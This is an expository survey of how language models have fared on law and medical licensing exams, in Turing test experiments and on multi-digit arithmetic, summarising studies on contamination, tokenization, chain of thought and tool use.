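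Written answers have improved more slowly. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), experts gave language models' essays an average of 25.6 out of 100. Even when given the relevant statutes, GPT-4o averaged 17.6 and Claude 3 Opus 37.1, though both models were old by then. *GPBam* (November 2026) reported results for 32 models on German public law exams. Claude Opus 5 scored 76.4 and the median model 30.2, though another model marked the answers.

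Law professors at the University of Maryland marked models on the same curve as their students. GPT-4-turbo's grades had ranged from B+ to D. In spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 got three A+s and nothing below a B (Blair-Stanek, Gifford and colleagues, *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s*, 2025). A year later, the newer GPT-5.5 got two A+s and nothing below a B+. Blair-Stanek and Tobin suspect that progress has stalled (*Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?*, 2026), but they acknowledge that eight exams are a small sample. A model that already gets A+s also has little room to improve on this scale.

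The best blind comparison is more favourable to the models. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, 2026), 16 law professors wrote and answered 40 questions that students might ask about contracts. They then judged 2,918 pairs of answers without knowing who or what had written them, and preferred the model's answer to a colleague's about 75% of the time.

### Medical licensing exams

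Researchers usually test medical knowledge with MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. A score of about 60% is roughly a pass.

| Year | System | MedQA score |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Best system when MedQA came out | 36.7% |
| 2022 | Google's Med-PaLM | 67% |
| 2023 | Med-PaLM 2 | 86.5% |
| 2024 | Google's Med-Gemini | 91.1% |

Google made Med-PaLM by adapting a general language model to medicine, but models could pass medical exams without this specialised training. In early 2023, ChatGPT scored at or near the pass mark on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, and GPT-4 passed comfortably later that year. Scores rose similarly on the German licensing exam. In *Comparison of the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4*, GPT-3.5 got 58% of 937 questions right and passed one exam out of three, while GPT-4 got 85% and passed all three. The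 pass mark was 60%, and students averaged 76%. Leading models now get nearly perfect scores on this kind of test.

### Why a pass means less for a model

A professional exam tests only some of the skills a job requires. This works for people because those who have the tested skills usually have the others too. Someone who takes the bar exam has normally spent seven years in higher education, and a new doctor has examined patients. If nearly all the people who pass a medical exam can also take a patient's history, then a pass is good evidence that a person can do it, even if the exam involves no patients. Nobody can assume the same of a language model, which learned medicine from text, without testing it with patients.

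Exam questions also leave out part of what doctors and lawyers do. A typical medical question gives everything needed for the answer, such as the patient's age, symptoms and test results, but a real patient may not mention the important symptom unless the doctor asks. Martínez points out that lawyers don't spend their days on multiple-choice questions, and that the Uniform Bar Exam covers general principles, not the law of any particular state. Martínez also compares a model's position to taking an open-book exam, because it has absorbed so much legal text, while human candidates have to work from memory.

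Published tests are also prone to contamination. MedQA has been public since 2020, so later models may have been trained on its questions and answers, and checks for copied questions can miss reworded ones. This can inflate scores, but it can't fully explain the progress, because models also do well on new exams such as Tokyo's.

### Patients, doctors and lawyers with a model to help

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how much of an LLM's medical knowledge reaches its users. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to use GPT-4o,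 Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly an internet search.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people with and without a model chose the right response about equally often, but those without one had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

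The conversations suggest that information was lost both before and after the model gave its advice. GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when it received the full scenario, but in only 65.7% of its conversations with users. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the user's first message left out important information. The users' final answers included a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time, a further drop of at least 31 percentage points. The models contributed to the errors by suggesting an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only about a third were right. Two users described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice from the model to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

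An exam would not have revealed the problem. Bean and colleagues also gave the models MedQA questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. The experiment took place in autumn 2024, before reasoning models were common, so newer models may be better at asking for missing details. But the participants had written descriptions of the scenarios, while people who are really ill have to notice their symptoms themselves.

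Doctors don't automatically benefit from a model either. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) summarises a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. Access to the model made no significant difference, though the model did well by itself. But a 2025 trial by the same group gave 92 physicians decisions about how to treat patients, and those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher.

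In 2025, Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues found larger benefits in law. They randomly assigned law students to do six legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview, with a specialised legal tool or without AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work. o1-preview raised productivity by 34% to 140% on the tasks where it made a significant difference, but it also introduced some made-up material. The students could direct and check the work, unlike in tests where a model has to complete paid freelance projects by itself.

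The largest of these studies, reported in 2025 by OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, covered 39,849 visits by real patients to 15 clinics. Some of the clinicians had a tool based on GPT-4o that read their notes during the visit and warned them about possible mistakes. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found that these clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without the tool. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the two groups, and OpenAI had an interest in a good result. But the tool avoided much of the trouble in the British experiment, because a trained clinician had already questioned the patient and the tool gave warnings without being asked.

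## Has a machine passed the Turing test?

Professional exams have fixed questions, but the test Alan Turing proposed lets the examiner ask about anything. *Computing machinery and intelligence* (Turing, 1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with one about a party game. An interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which, while the woman tries to help and the man tries to mislead. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. The machine does well if the interrogator chooses wrongly as often as when a man plays that part.

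Researchers now usually have a machine and a person both try to seem human. In the three-party version, the interrogator talks to both and chooses which one is human, so an interrogator who can't tell them apart is right half the time. In the two-party version, the interrogator talks to one of them and decides whether it is human.

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. This was a forecast, not a scoring rule, as Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues point out in *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (2025). Many people have nonetheless treated it as a pass mark, so that a program passes by fooling 30% of its judges. In 1952 Turing described a two-party version with a jury, and claimed a limit himself when he said that it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine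 passed.

### Early programs and their excuses

Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA (1966) imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning a user's statements into questions. Some users treated it as if it understood them, though Weizenbaum objected to treating ELIZA as a candidate for Turing's test. In 1972 Kenneth Colby and colleagues gave psychiatrists transcripts of interviews with real patients and with PARRY, a program that simulated paranoia. The psychiatrists found it hard to tell the patients from the program. But they did not ask their own questions, and PARRY's odd answers could be attributed to paranoia.

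The Loebner Prize was an annual Turing test contest that ran from 1991 to 2019. At first, the jury could discuss only one topic, which the hidden partner chose. From 1994, the contest offered a silver medal and $25,000 to any program that convinced half the jury it was human. None did, so each year's best program got only a bronze medal.

In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. It had convinced ten of 30 judges in five-minute conversations, which beats 30%. The standard error of that score is

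√(0.33 × 0.67 / 30) ≈ 0.09,

or nine percentage points, so the lead over 30% means very little. The chatbot also posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. In *Ray Kurzweil and others say Turing test not passed*, a news report from that month, the futurist Ray Kurzweil complains that the boy's age and second-language English excused the program's failings.

### Jones and Bergen's experiments

*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports a controlled two-party experiment with 500 people recruited online. One group acted as human witnesses. Each of the others spent five minutes questioning a single witness, which was a person, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or ELIZA. The pass mark was 50%, and ELIZA served as a check that interrogators could catch a weak program.

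Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, ELIZA 22%, and real people 67%. GPT-4 therefore met the 50% standard, although interrogators judged it to be human significantly less often than they did real people.

The three-party version avoids this problem because the interrogator always compares the machine directly with a person. Jones and Bergen released such an experiment in 2025 and published it as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). They recruited 126 psychology students and 158 online workers, who played 1,023 games of up to five minutes. Each participant was the interrogator in four rounds and a witness in four. In a later experiment, 205 other people played 396 games of 15 minutes.

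The table shows the share of games in which interrogators judged the witness to be the human. "Persona" means the model had instructions to play a particular character.

| Witness | Two-party, 5 minutes | Three-party, 5 minutes | Three-party, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | 59% |
| GPT-4.5, persona | – | 73% | – |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | – | 36% | – |
| LLaMa 3.1, persona | – | 56% | 56% |
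| LLaMa 3.1, no persona | – | 38% | – |
| GPT-4o, no persona | – | 21% | – |
| GPT-4, persona | 54% | – | – |
| GPT-3.5, persona | 50% | – | – |
| ELIZA | 22% | 23% | 17% |
| People | 67% | – | – |

A pass mark of 30% is low. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, reached 27% among the online workers in the five-minute games.

The students were harder to fool than the online workers, perhaps because they could ask each other about campus life. LLaMa with a persona won 45% of its games against students and 65% against online workers. GPT-4.5 with a persona still won 69% of its games against students.

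A machine scores above 50% when interrogators choose it over the real person more often than not. Jones and Bergen's explanation is that interrogators choose whoever best fits their idea of a person, or least resembles their idea of an AI. Some of them chose ELIZA because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. This is a better explanation than that of Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), who argue in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* that such a score is a sign of a badly run experiment.

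### Why the persona mattered

Even without a persona, GPT-4.5's prompt explained that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. The prompt also included recent news and the instructions that the human players had received. The persona prompt instructed it to act as a young, rather introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. Adding the persona doubled its score.

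Interrogators mostly made small talk. They asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, and their most common reasons for a verdict were the witness's writing style and the flow of the conversation. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs of a real person. A chatbot normally writes correctly and knows a great deal, so its usual manner gives it away. In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Jones says that with the right prompts models can show "the same tone, directness, humor and fallibility as humans". The models could evidently write this way already, but they had to be told to.

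Temtsin and colleagues noticed that the persona in the 2024 experiment closely resembled Eugene Goostman. Posing as a slangy teenager does excuse some weak answers, as Goostman's persona did, since nobody expects a teenager to write long or careful ones. But in the three-party games, an excuse for weak answers isn't enough, because the interrogator can choose the real person in the other window. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old.

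Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 the instructions meant for human players and asked it to write its own persona prompt. They then ran a three-party test in Finnish, expecting the model to do worse than in English. After 36 games, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. Judges who relied on language, most often on colloquial Finnish, were wrong more often than right.

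This sample is small enough that its 95% margin of error includes judges being right nearly two-thirds of the time. The games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but the judges asked only about five questions each, so this wasn't really a long interrogation.

### Stricter tests

The clearest failure was GPT-4-Turbo's in a test by Temtsin and colleagues, who followed Turing's instructions as closely as they could and set no time limit. Of 37 interrogators, 36 correctly identified the machine. When the researchers ran the game with a man and a woman for comparison, only 16 of 37 were right. The median game against the machine took 12 minutes, and they concluded that the usual five minutes is too short.

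Game length probably isn't the main reason for the different results. In their own experiment, longer games weren't significantly more accurate, and GPT-5 and LLaMa later passed at 15 minutes. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people identified real group discussions 61% of the time, and again length made no significant difference. A more likely reason is that GPT-4-Turbo was an older model and its prompt told it to answer "in formal language", whereas Jones and Bergen had told theirs to use slang.

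The format and the judges' motivation may matter more. Rahimov and colleagues gave a very small model (one billion weights) a humanlike persona and tested it in two ways. In a two-minute chat with the model alone, 18 of 41 judges identified it as an AI. In a five-minute test beside a person, 22 of 31 were right. The second group could also earn a bonus for a correct answer and had passed a quiz on the rules, so it's impossible to say which change helped. Jones and Bergen paid no such bonus. But we can't infer from a model this small whether motivated judges would catch GPT-5.

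Interrogators can also miss real differences. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, showed people pairs of written answers to questions about short stories, one by a person and one by a GPT model. More than 3,800 people took part in the whole study. On a scale where 0 means guessing, people scored 0.77 at picking out GPT-5's answer and 0.27 at picking out the person's. GPT-5 scored about 2 on both tasks. A simple statistical program that used features such as typos and punctuation was right 92.5% of the time with GPT-5's answers and 98.3% with GPT-4's. So GPT-5's writing was still measurably different from people's, but most people made poor use of the clues.

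Imitating a particular person is harder when the judge knows them. *Individual Turing Test* (2026) found that strangers often preferred a model's imitation of a person's messages to the real ones, but acquaintances preferred the real ones. For *Who are you?* (2026), Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues built an imitation of one of themselves from ten years of messages. In live chats, 13 of 20 friends and colleagues picked the real person. That isn't significantly better than chance, but an experiment this small could have detected only a large difference.

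### What would a pass prove?

The philosopher and cognitive scientist Robert French argued in 1990 that a skilled interrogator could always expose a machine that hadn't lived as people do. The interrogator could ask, for example, how good a name "Flugblogs" would be for a breakfast cereal, or how well a pen would serve as a weapon. People's answers depend on many associations built up over a lifetime. The interrogator could survey people beforehand and pick as the human the player whose answers were closer to theirs.

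French intended this as a criticism of the test, because an intelligent machine could fail it merely for not being human. As a prediction, it is still open. The interrogators who beat chance most reliably in the three-party experiment typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its instructions, and asking about human experiences was one of the least effective strategies. But nobody in these studies used French's survey method. GPT-4's choices of endings for invented adjectives differed from those of English speakers, which suggests such questions could still work. French acknowledged in 2012 that enough data about human lives might let a machine answer them.

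Ned Block's 1981 objection to the Turing test would apply even to a machine that no judge could ever tell from a human. Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length and looks up its next reply. He argued that it would pass the test but be no more intelligent than a toaster. He concluded that intelligence depends on how a machine produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

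No real machine could work by looking up whole conversations. If a chat has 80 words and each could be any of five sensible choices, there are 5⁸⁰, or about 10⁵⁶, possible chats. LLaMa 3.1 has only 405 billion weights, so it must work some other way. Block's example proves that passing the test doesn't logically guarantee intelligence, but a pass can still be evidence of it.

A defender of Turing can reply that Turing never meant the game as a definition of thinking. He thought the question of whether machines can think was too vague to be worth discussing, and replaced it with one that people could settle by experiment. He also pointed out that we can observe only other people's behaviour, and politely assume that they think. This is a good answer to Block, but it leaves open whether the new question is a useful substitute for the old one.

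The results suggest that the Turing test is a poor measure of intelligence. Without a persona, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, though it could answer university exam questions and ELIZA couldn't. GPT-4.5's score doubled when it adopted a persona, though the persona made it no more intelligent. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures humanlikeness, and that a pass is at most one piece of evidence about intelligence. The Winograd schemas were an earlier attempt to replace the test with one that didn't reward deception. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) describes a recent proposal in *Science* that researchers stop judging AI by whether it can imitate or replace a person.

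### Which versions have machines passed?

With ordinary people as judges, machines with a suitable persona have passed the five-minute test in both its two-party and three-party forms, and the three-party test at 15 minutes. Turing's forecast for about the year 2000 came true in 2014 if one accepts Goostman's result, and otherwise by 2024. If the three-party result of 2025 is what Turing had in mind in 1952, his estimate of "at least 100 years" was 27 years too long. No machine has yet passed a test of several hours against experts who know what to look for.

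A bet between Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor depends on a test of roughly this kind. In *Bet 1*, Kapor (2002) predicted that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins, or to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules. Three judges each interview one computer and three people, spending two hours with each. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

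With only three judges, luck will matter. If each judge independently takes a player for human with probability p, the chance of convincing at least two is

3p²(1 − p) + p³.

In the 2024 experiment, p was 0.67 for people, so an ordinary person would pass this part only about 75% of the time. GPT-4's p was 0.54, which gives it a 56% chance. Two hours with carefully chosen judges would probably lower both chances, and the computer would also have to do well in the ranking.

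The bet was still open in December 2026, and nobody appears to have held an official session. Kurzweil can call for a session before the final one in 2029, but he has to provide or raise the money for it. Barnett (2020) put the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* to forecasters on the website Metaculus, who at one point gave Kurzweil's side an 85% chance.

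## By what means were the limits overcome?

A persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's score in the Turing test with no other change to the model. Causes are seldom this easy to separate, because developers had usually enlarged the network, collected more text and changed the training between the first model that failed a task and the first that managed it. Arithmetic is a good case for separating the effects of these changes, because researchers can write as many new problems as they need, mark the answers automatically and change one thing at a time.

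*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020), which argues that form alone can't teach a model meaning, also claims a limit on arithmetic. In an appendix, Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" and generated five continuations. Four gave the answers seven, six, ten and five, and the other turned into a story without giving a number. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any system trained only to predict text.

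This was out of date when they presented it in July 2020, because OpenAI had published its paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, in May. The company had trained GPT-3 only to predict text, and tested it with some solved examples in the prompt.

| Digits in each number | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 98.9% | 29.2% |
| 3 | 80.2% | 94.2% | – |
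| 4 | 25–26% | 25–26% | – |
| 5 | 9–10% | 9–10% | – |

Bender and Koller could defend themselves by noting that they allow some text to give a learner partial access to meaning, such as the tests programmers write to pair a program's inputs with the right outputs. Sums with their answers are much like these tests. But ordinary web text is full of such sums, so on this defence a pure language model could learn arithmetic after all. Their claim about meaning in general is unaffected, since a correct sum doesn't show that GPT-3 connected the word "eight" with eight of anything.

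The limit on multiplication took longer to overcome. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri, Lu and colleagues found that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. They also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect at problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed at larger ones, even when its training examples included the worked steps. Training it long after it had stopped improving, in one run that cost $50,000, made no difference. They concluded that producing an answer one word at a time is a "fundamental challenge" that asking for step-by-step solutions can't resolve.

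### Why carrying is hard in one pass

Multiplying 387 by 469 without writing down intermediate results requires multiplying every digit of the first number by every digit of the second, adding the products column by column, and keeping track of the carries.

| Column | Products | Carried in | Total | Digit | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7×9 = 63 | 0 | 63 | 3 | 6 |
| Tens | 7×6 + 8×9 = 114 | 6 | 120 | 0 | 12 |
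| Hundreds | 7×4 + 8×6 + 3×9 = 103 | 12 | 115 | 5 | 11 |
| Thousands | 8×4 + 3×6 = 50 | 11 | 61 | 1 | 6 |
| Ten thousands | 3×4 = 12 | 6 | 18 | 8 | 1 |
| Hundred thousands | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The answer is 181,503. A carrying error in one column can change digits further left. If the units column carried 5 instead of 6, the tens would total 119 instead of 120, only 11 would carry, and the hundreds digit would be 4 instead of 5. A language model normally writes the leftmost digit first, so it has to work out the carries before it writes anything, using a fixed number of layers.

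The first and last digits of a product are easier to get right than the middle ones. Dziri and colleagues point out that the last digit depends only on the last digits of the two numbers being multiplied, and that the first digits of those numbers usually give a good guess at the first digit of the product. A model can learn these shortcuts and still get the middle digits wrong.

The method taught in school avoids the difficulty. To multiply 387 by 469, it works out 387 × 9 = 3,483, 387 × 60 = 23,220 and 387 × 400 = 154,800, then adds the results. Each of these products can be worked out digit by digit. For 387 × 9, the steps are: 7 × 9 = 63, so 3 is written and 6 carried; 8 × 9 + 6 = 78, so 8 is written and 7 carried; and 3 × 9 + 7 = 34. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) observes that each step needs only two digits and a carry,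 and concludes that the difficulty comes from how models lay out the calculation, not from multiplication itself.

Small models still have trouble with multiplication when they answer directly. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave five of them 16,991 multiplications, and the models did worse as more columns produced a carry. A problem like 40 × 22, with no carries, was easier than one like 99 × 55, with three. One of the better models, Qwen3.5-2B, got 56.4% right. Its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average, so it usually got the rough size of the product right.

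### Digits and letters inside tokens

Another difficulty comes from the way models receive text. Software splits the text into *tokens*, which may be whole words, parts of words or a few digits, and gives each distinct token a number. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split long numbers into groups of three digits starting from the left, so 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0, whereas people group digits from the right, as in 8,302,080.

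Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, illustrate the problem with 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536. The first chunks of the two numbers, 830 and 352, add to 1,182, but the first chunk of the answer is 118, so the chunks of the answer don't line up with those of the question. When the answer was longer than either number, as it is here, GPT-3.5 was right 8.25% of the time. Nearly all its wrong answers had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong.

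Writing numbers with commas makes the software group their digits from the right. On additions of seven- to nine-digit numbers, this raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Other separators, such as spaces or # signs, worked about as well, so the improvement came from the grouping, not from the familiar look of the commas. The models could already add long numbers, and a test without commas would have underestimated them.

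Tokenization also obscures the letters in a word. A model may receive "strawberry" as "str", "aw" and "berry", which is the usual explanation for why models could not count its r's (explained in *From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). GPT-3 could almost never reverse the letters of a word, even when given examples.

Tokens make letters harder to count, but they aren't the whole explanation. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that a model could learn how many r's each token contains and add them up: 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. *CharBench* (2025) found that errors depended more on how often the letter occurred than on how the tokenizer split the word. Some models also fail to count repeated whole words, where no letters are hidden. Venkatesh's *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) examined small Llama and Qwen models doing this and found the right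 count in nearly every layer, but a late layer replaced it with a fixed wrong answer.

### Scale

The simplest way to improve a model is to make it bigger. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in several sizes. The version with 13 billion weights got about half of the two-digit additions and subtractions right and less than 10% on every other kind of arithmetic problem. The full version, with 175 billion, got all the two-digit additions right and 80.2% of the three-digit ones. The versions were otherwise much alike, so this is good evidence that scale caused the improvement.

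Scale has done less for multiplication in one pass. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (2025), Kreitner, Hager and colleagues found that GPT-5, released five years after GPT-3, got only 14.2% of multiplications right with its reasoning set to the minimum. Their numbers had up to 15 significant digits, so the problems were much harder than GPT-3's. In Bolton and colleagues' test, a Qwen model with 0.8 billion weights did slightly better than one with 2 billion. Size does help when models are trained for arithmetic. In the MathGLM family, accuracy on products of five-digit numbers rose from 56% with 100 million weights to 90% with 2 billion.

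### Written steps and reinforcement learning

Chain of thought made a bigger difference, and its effect is easy to measure because the same model can answer with or without it. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) gave GPT-4 a few examples that either showed the steps or omitted them.

| Problem | GPT-4, answer only | GPT-4, written steps |
|---|---|---|
| 4 digits × 4 digits | 4% | 77% |
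| 5 × 5 | 0% | 44% |
| 7 × 7 | 0% | 3% |
| 9 × 9 | 0% | 0% |

The bottom half of the table looks like what Dziri and colleagues predicted. They argued that mistakes accumulate: if a model gets each token right with probability p, it gets n tokens in a row right with probability pⁿ. The written steps for a nine-digit product take 246 tokens. At 99% per token, the chance of getting through them without a mistake is

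0.99²⁴⁶ ≈ 0.08,

and at 99.9% it is about 0.78. A modest gain in reliability per step can therefore turn near-certain failure into usual success. The formula also assumes that the model never notices a mistake and goes back, which nothing in the design of a language model prevents.

Reinforcement learning encourages both. A program can grade the answer to a multiplication problem, so developers can have the model try many problems and reward whatever leads to right answers, including checking its own work. Kreitner and colleagues tested several models with and without long reasoning, and told them not to use a calculator.

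| Model | Little or no reasoning | Maximal reasoning | Average tokens, maximal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 97.8% | 8,749 |
| Qwen3 235B | 18.2% | 64.2% | 5,789 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 20.2% | 63.6% | 6,921 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.6% | 42.2% | 11,901 |

Gemini wrote more than GPT-5 and did much worse, so a long chain of thought isn't enough by itself. Kreitner and colleagues couldn't be sure that the closed models had followed the instruction about calculators, so they treat those scores as upper bounds.

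This experiment doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the written steps. In *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), Qwen3-8B was asked for 62 × 79. It correctly wrote the partial products, 558 and 4,340, but added them up to 4,858. After reinforcement learning, it gave the correct answer, 4,898. One example can't show how large the gain was, but addition is a plausible source of errors. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), a very small model got its partial products right but still scored 0% on multi-digit multiplication, because its format required it to add as many as nine numbers in one step.

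Dziri and colleagues were right about the models of 2023, and they were careful to write that transformers "could be" inherently limited. But the stronger claim that step-by-step solutions can't resolve the problem held for only about two years. Models now multiply long numbers by writing out the steps, while still producing one token at a time.

### Calculators and code

A model doesn't need to multiply if it can call a program that does. To find 387 × 469, it writes a line of code, a computer runs the code, and the model copies the result. Luyu Gao and colleagues measured the benefit in 2023 by replacing the numbers in GSM8K's word problems with much larger ones. When OpenAI's Codex wrote its steps in words, it solved about 66% of the original problems but less than a quarter of the altered ones. When it wrote short programs instead, it solved about 61% of the altered ones.

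Most of the remaining errors must have come from setting up the wrong calculation, which a calculator can't fix. Kreitner and colleagues add that calling a tool takes time and gives the model another chance to make a mistake. They call both tools and long reasoning "merely crutches", because neither gives the model itself the ability to calculate.

Whether a model that uses a tool has overcome a limit depends on the claim. Bender and Koller wrote about pure language models, so a model with a calculator would not refute them. But a model that used a calculator to do a company's accounts would refute the claim that AI can't do them.

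### Number formats and special training

Developers can also change how a model receives numbers. Kreitner and colleagues represent each number as a single token made from the bits that computers use to store it. This format writes a number as a fraction between 1 and 2 times a power of 2, so 6 is 1.5 × 2² and 10 is 1.25 × 2³. Their product is found by multiplying the fractions and adding the exponents, which gives 1.875 × 2⁵, or 60.

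One experiment compared small networks of 117 million weights that differed in their number format. They did multiplication without writing out any steps. By the experiment's measure, the network with ordinary tokens got the first 45% of the digits right before its first mistake, the one that read single digits got 89%, and the one with the new format got 99%.

Special training examples can also help, but the gains tend to be narrow. Writing answers backwards, with the units first, lets the model produce each digit once the carry has been computed. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) reports that, after fine-tuning, GPT-3 was better at addition with reversed answers but worse at subtraction, possibly because it had to unlearn the usual order. In *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023), a GPT-2 model trained to split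 numbers into digits did well on four- and five-digit problems, where the much larger GPT-3 did badly. Prompting GPT-3 to split numbers the same way, without training it, made its results worse.

### Taking the steps away again

Deng and colleagues found that a model can learn from written steps and then answer without writing them. They first train the model on complete solutions. For 12 × 34, with all numbers written backwards, the model sees "84 + 063" (48 + 360) before the answer "804". They then delete the first symbol of the working, later the second, and so on until the model goes straight from question to answer.

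GPT-2 Small, with 117 million weights, reached 99% accuracy at multiplying nine-digit numbers this way. When trained on questions and answers alone, it got none right, and GPT-4 got none right either. The network trained this way also answered about 11 times as fast as a version that wrote out its steps. But with 11-digit numbers it could no longer take in all the steps, so the method is limited by the size of the network.

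*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) investigated why ordinary training fails, using a two-layer network that multiplied four-digit numbers. Ordinary training got less than 1% of answers right, while training that gradually removed the intermediate steps got 100%. With ordinary training, the network quickly learned the digits at both ends of the answer but never learned the four in the middle. A 12-layer network also failed to learn those middle digits.

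The successful network computed products of single digits in its first layer, stored them at different positions in the text, and retrieved the ones it needed in its second. When Bai and colleagues trained another network to predict the running total in each column as well as the answer, it learned to multiply without seeing written steps. So two layers were enough for this task, but ordinary training didn't find the right weights, as also happened with parity.

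### Did the models already know the answers?

Contamination, which may also improve scores, is close to impossible for long multiplication. There are about 8 × 10¹⁷ ways to pair two nine-digit numbers, and Deng and colleagues trained their network on 808,000 examples. Even for three-digit addition, OpenAI found only 17 of its 2,000 test problems in GPT-3's training data. GPT-3 also made mistakes that reciting memorized answers would not explain, such as failing to carry a 1.

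Dziri and colleagues suggested a subtler form of memorisation, in which a model matches pieces of a new calculation to pieces it has seen. This is harder to rule out, but anyone who has memorised the times tables also reuses pieces, and GPT-5's success with long numbers suggests that it can combine them in new ways.

Word problems are more vulnerable to memorisation, because there are fewer of them and they are on the web. OpenAI published GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, in 2021. To check whether models had memorised it, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, paid people to write 1,205 similar problems, called GSM1k. The new test wasn't harder, since people solved slightly more of the new problems than the old ones in 15 minutes (4.36 against 4.07). When shown four old problems and one new one,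 people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing.

The models with the largest drops scored 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, dropped by 6% but still solved more than half of them. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models dropped little or not at all. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two models from before GSM8K, also scored about the same on both sets, as expected if contamination caused the drops.

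A strong enough model probably learns to solve problems like those in the test whether or not it has seen some of them. The leading companies may instead have been better at keeping test questions out of their training data, but Zhang and colleagues doubt it, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that didn't do worse on the new problems, and a company would be unlikely to clean the data for only one model.

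A test stays new only while it is unpublished, so Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private. They promised to release it by June 2025, or earlier if three independently developed open models reached 95%. They still had to send the questions to the companies whose models they tested, so they held back a few extra problems in case the rest leaked.

Altering old questions takes less work than writing new ones. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turns GSM8K problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. In one, James writes a 3-page letter to 2 friends twice a week, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624 pages a year. If Aisha writes 5 pages to 3 friends instead, the answer is 1,560, and a model that has memorised 624 gets it wrong. This catches memorised answers but not memorised methods, since the same steps solve every version. Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier study of this kind that found signs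 of substantial contamination in the MATH benchmark, even for leading models. Some high scores on MATH may therefore be inflated, though this can't explain success on new olympiad problems.

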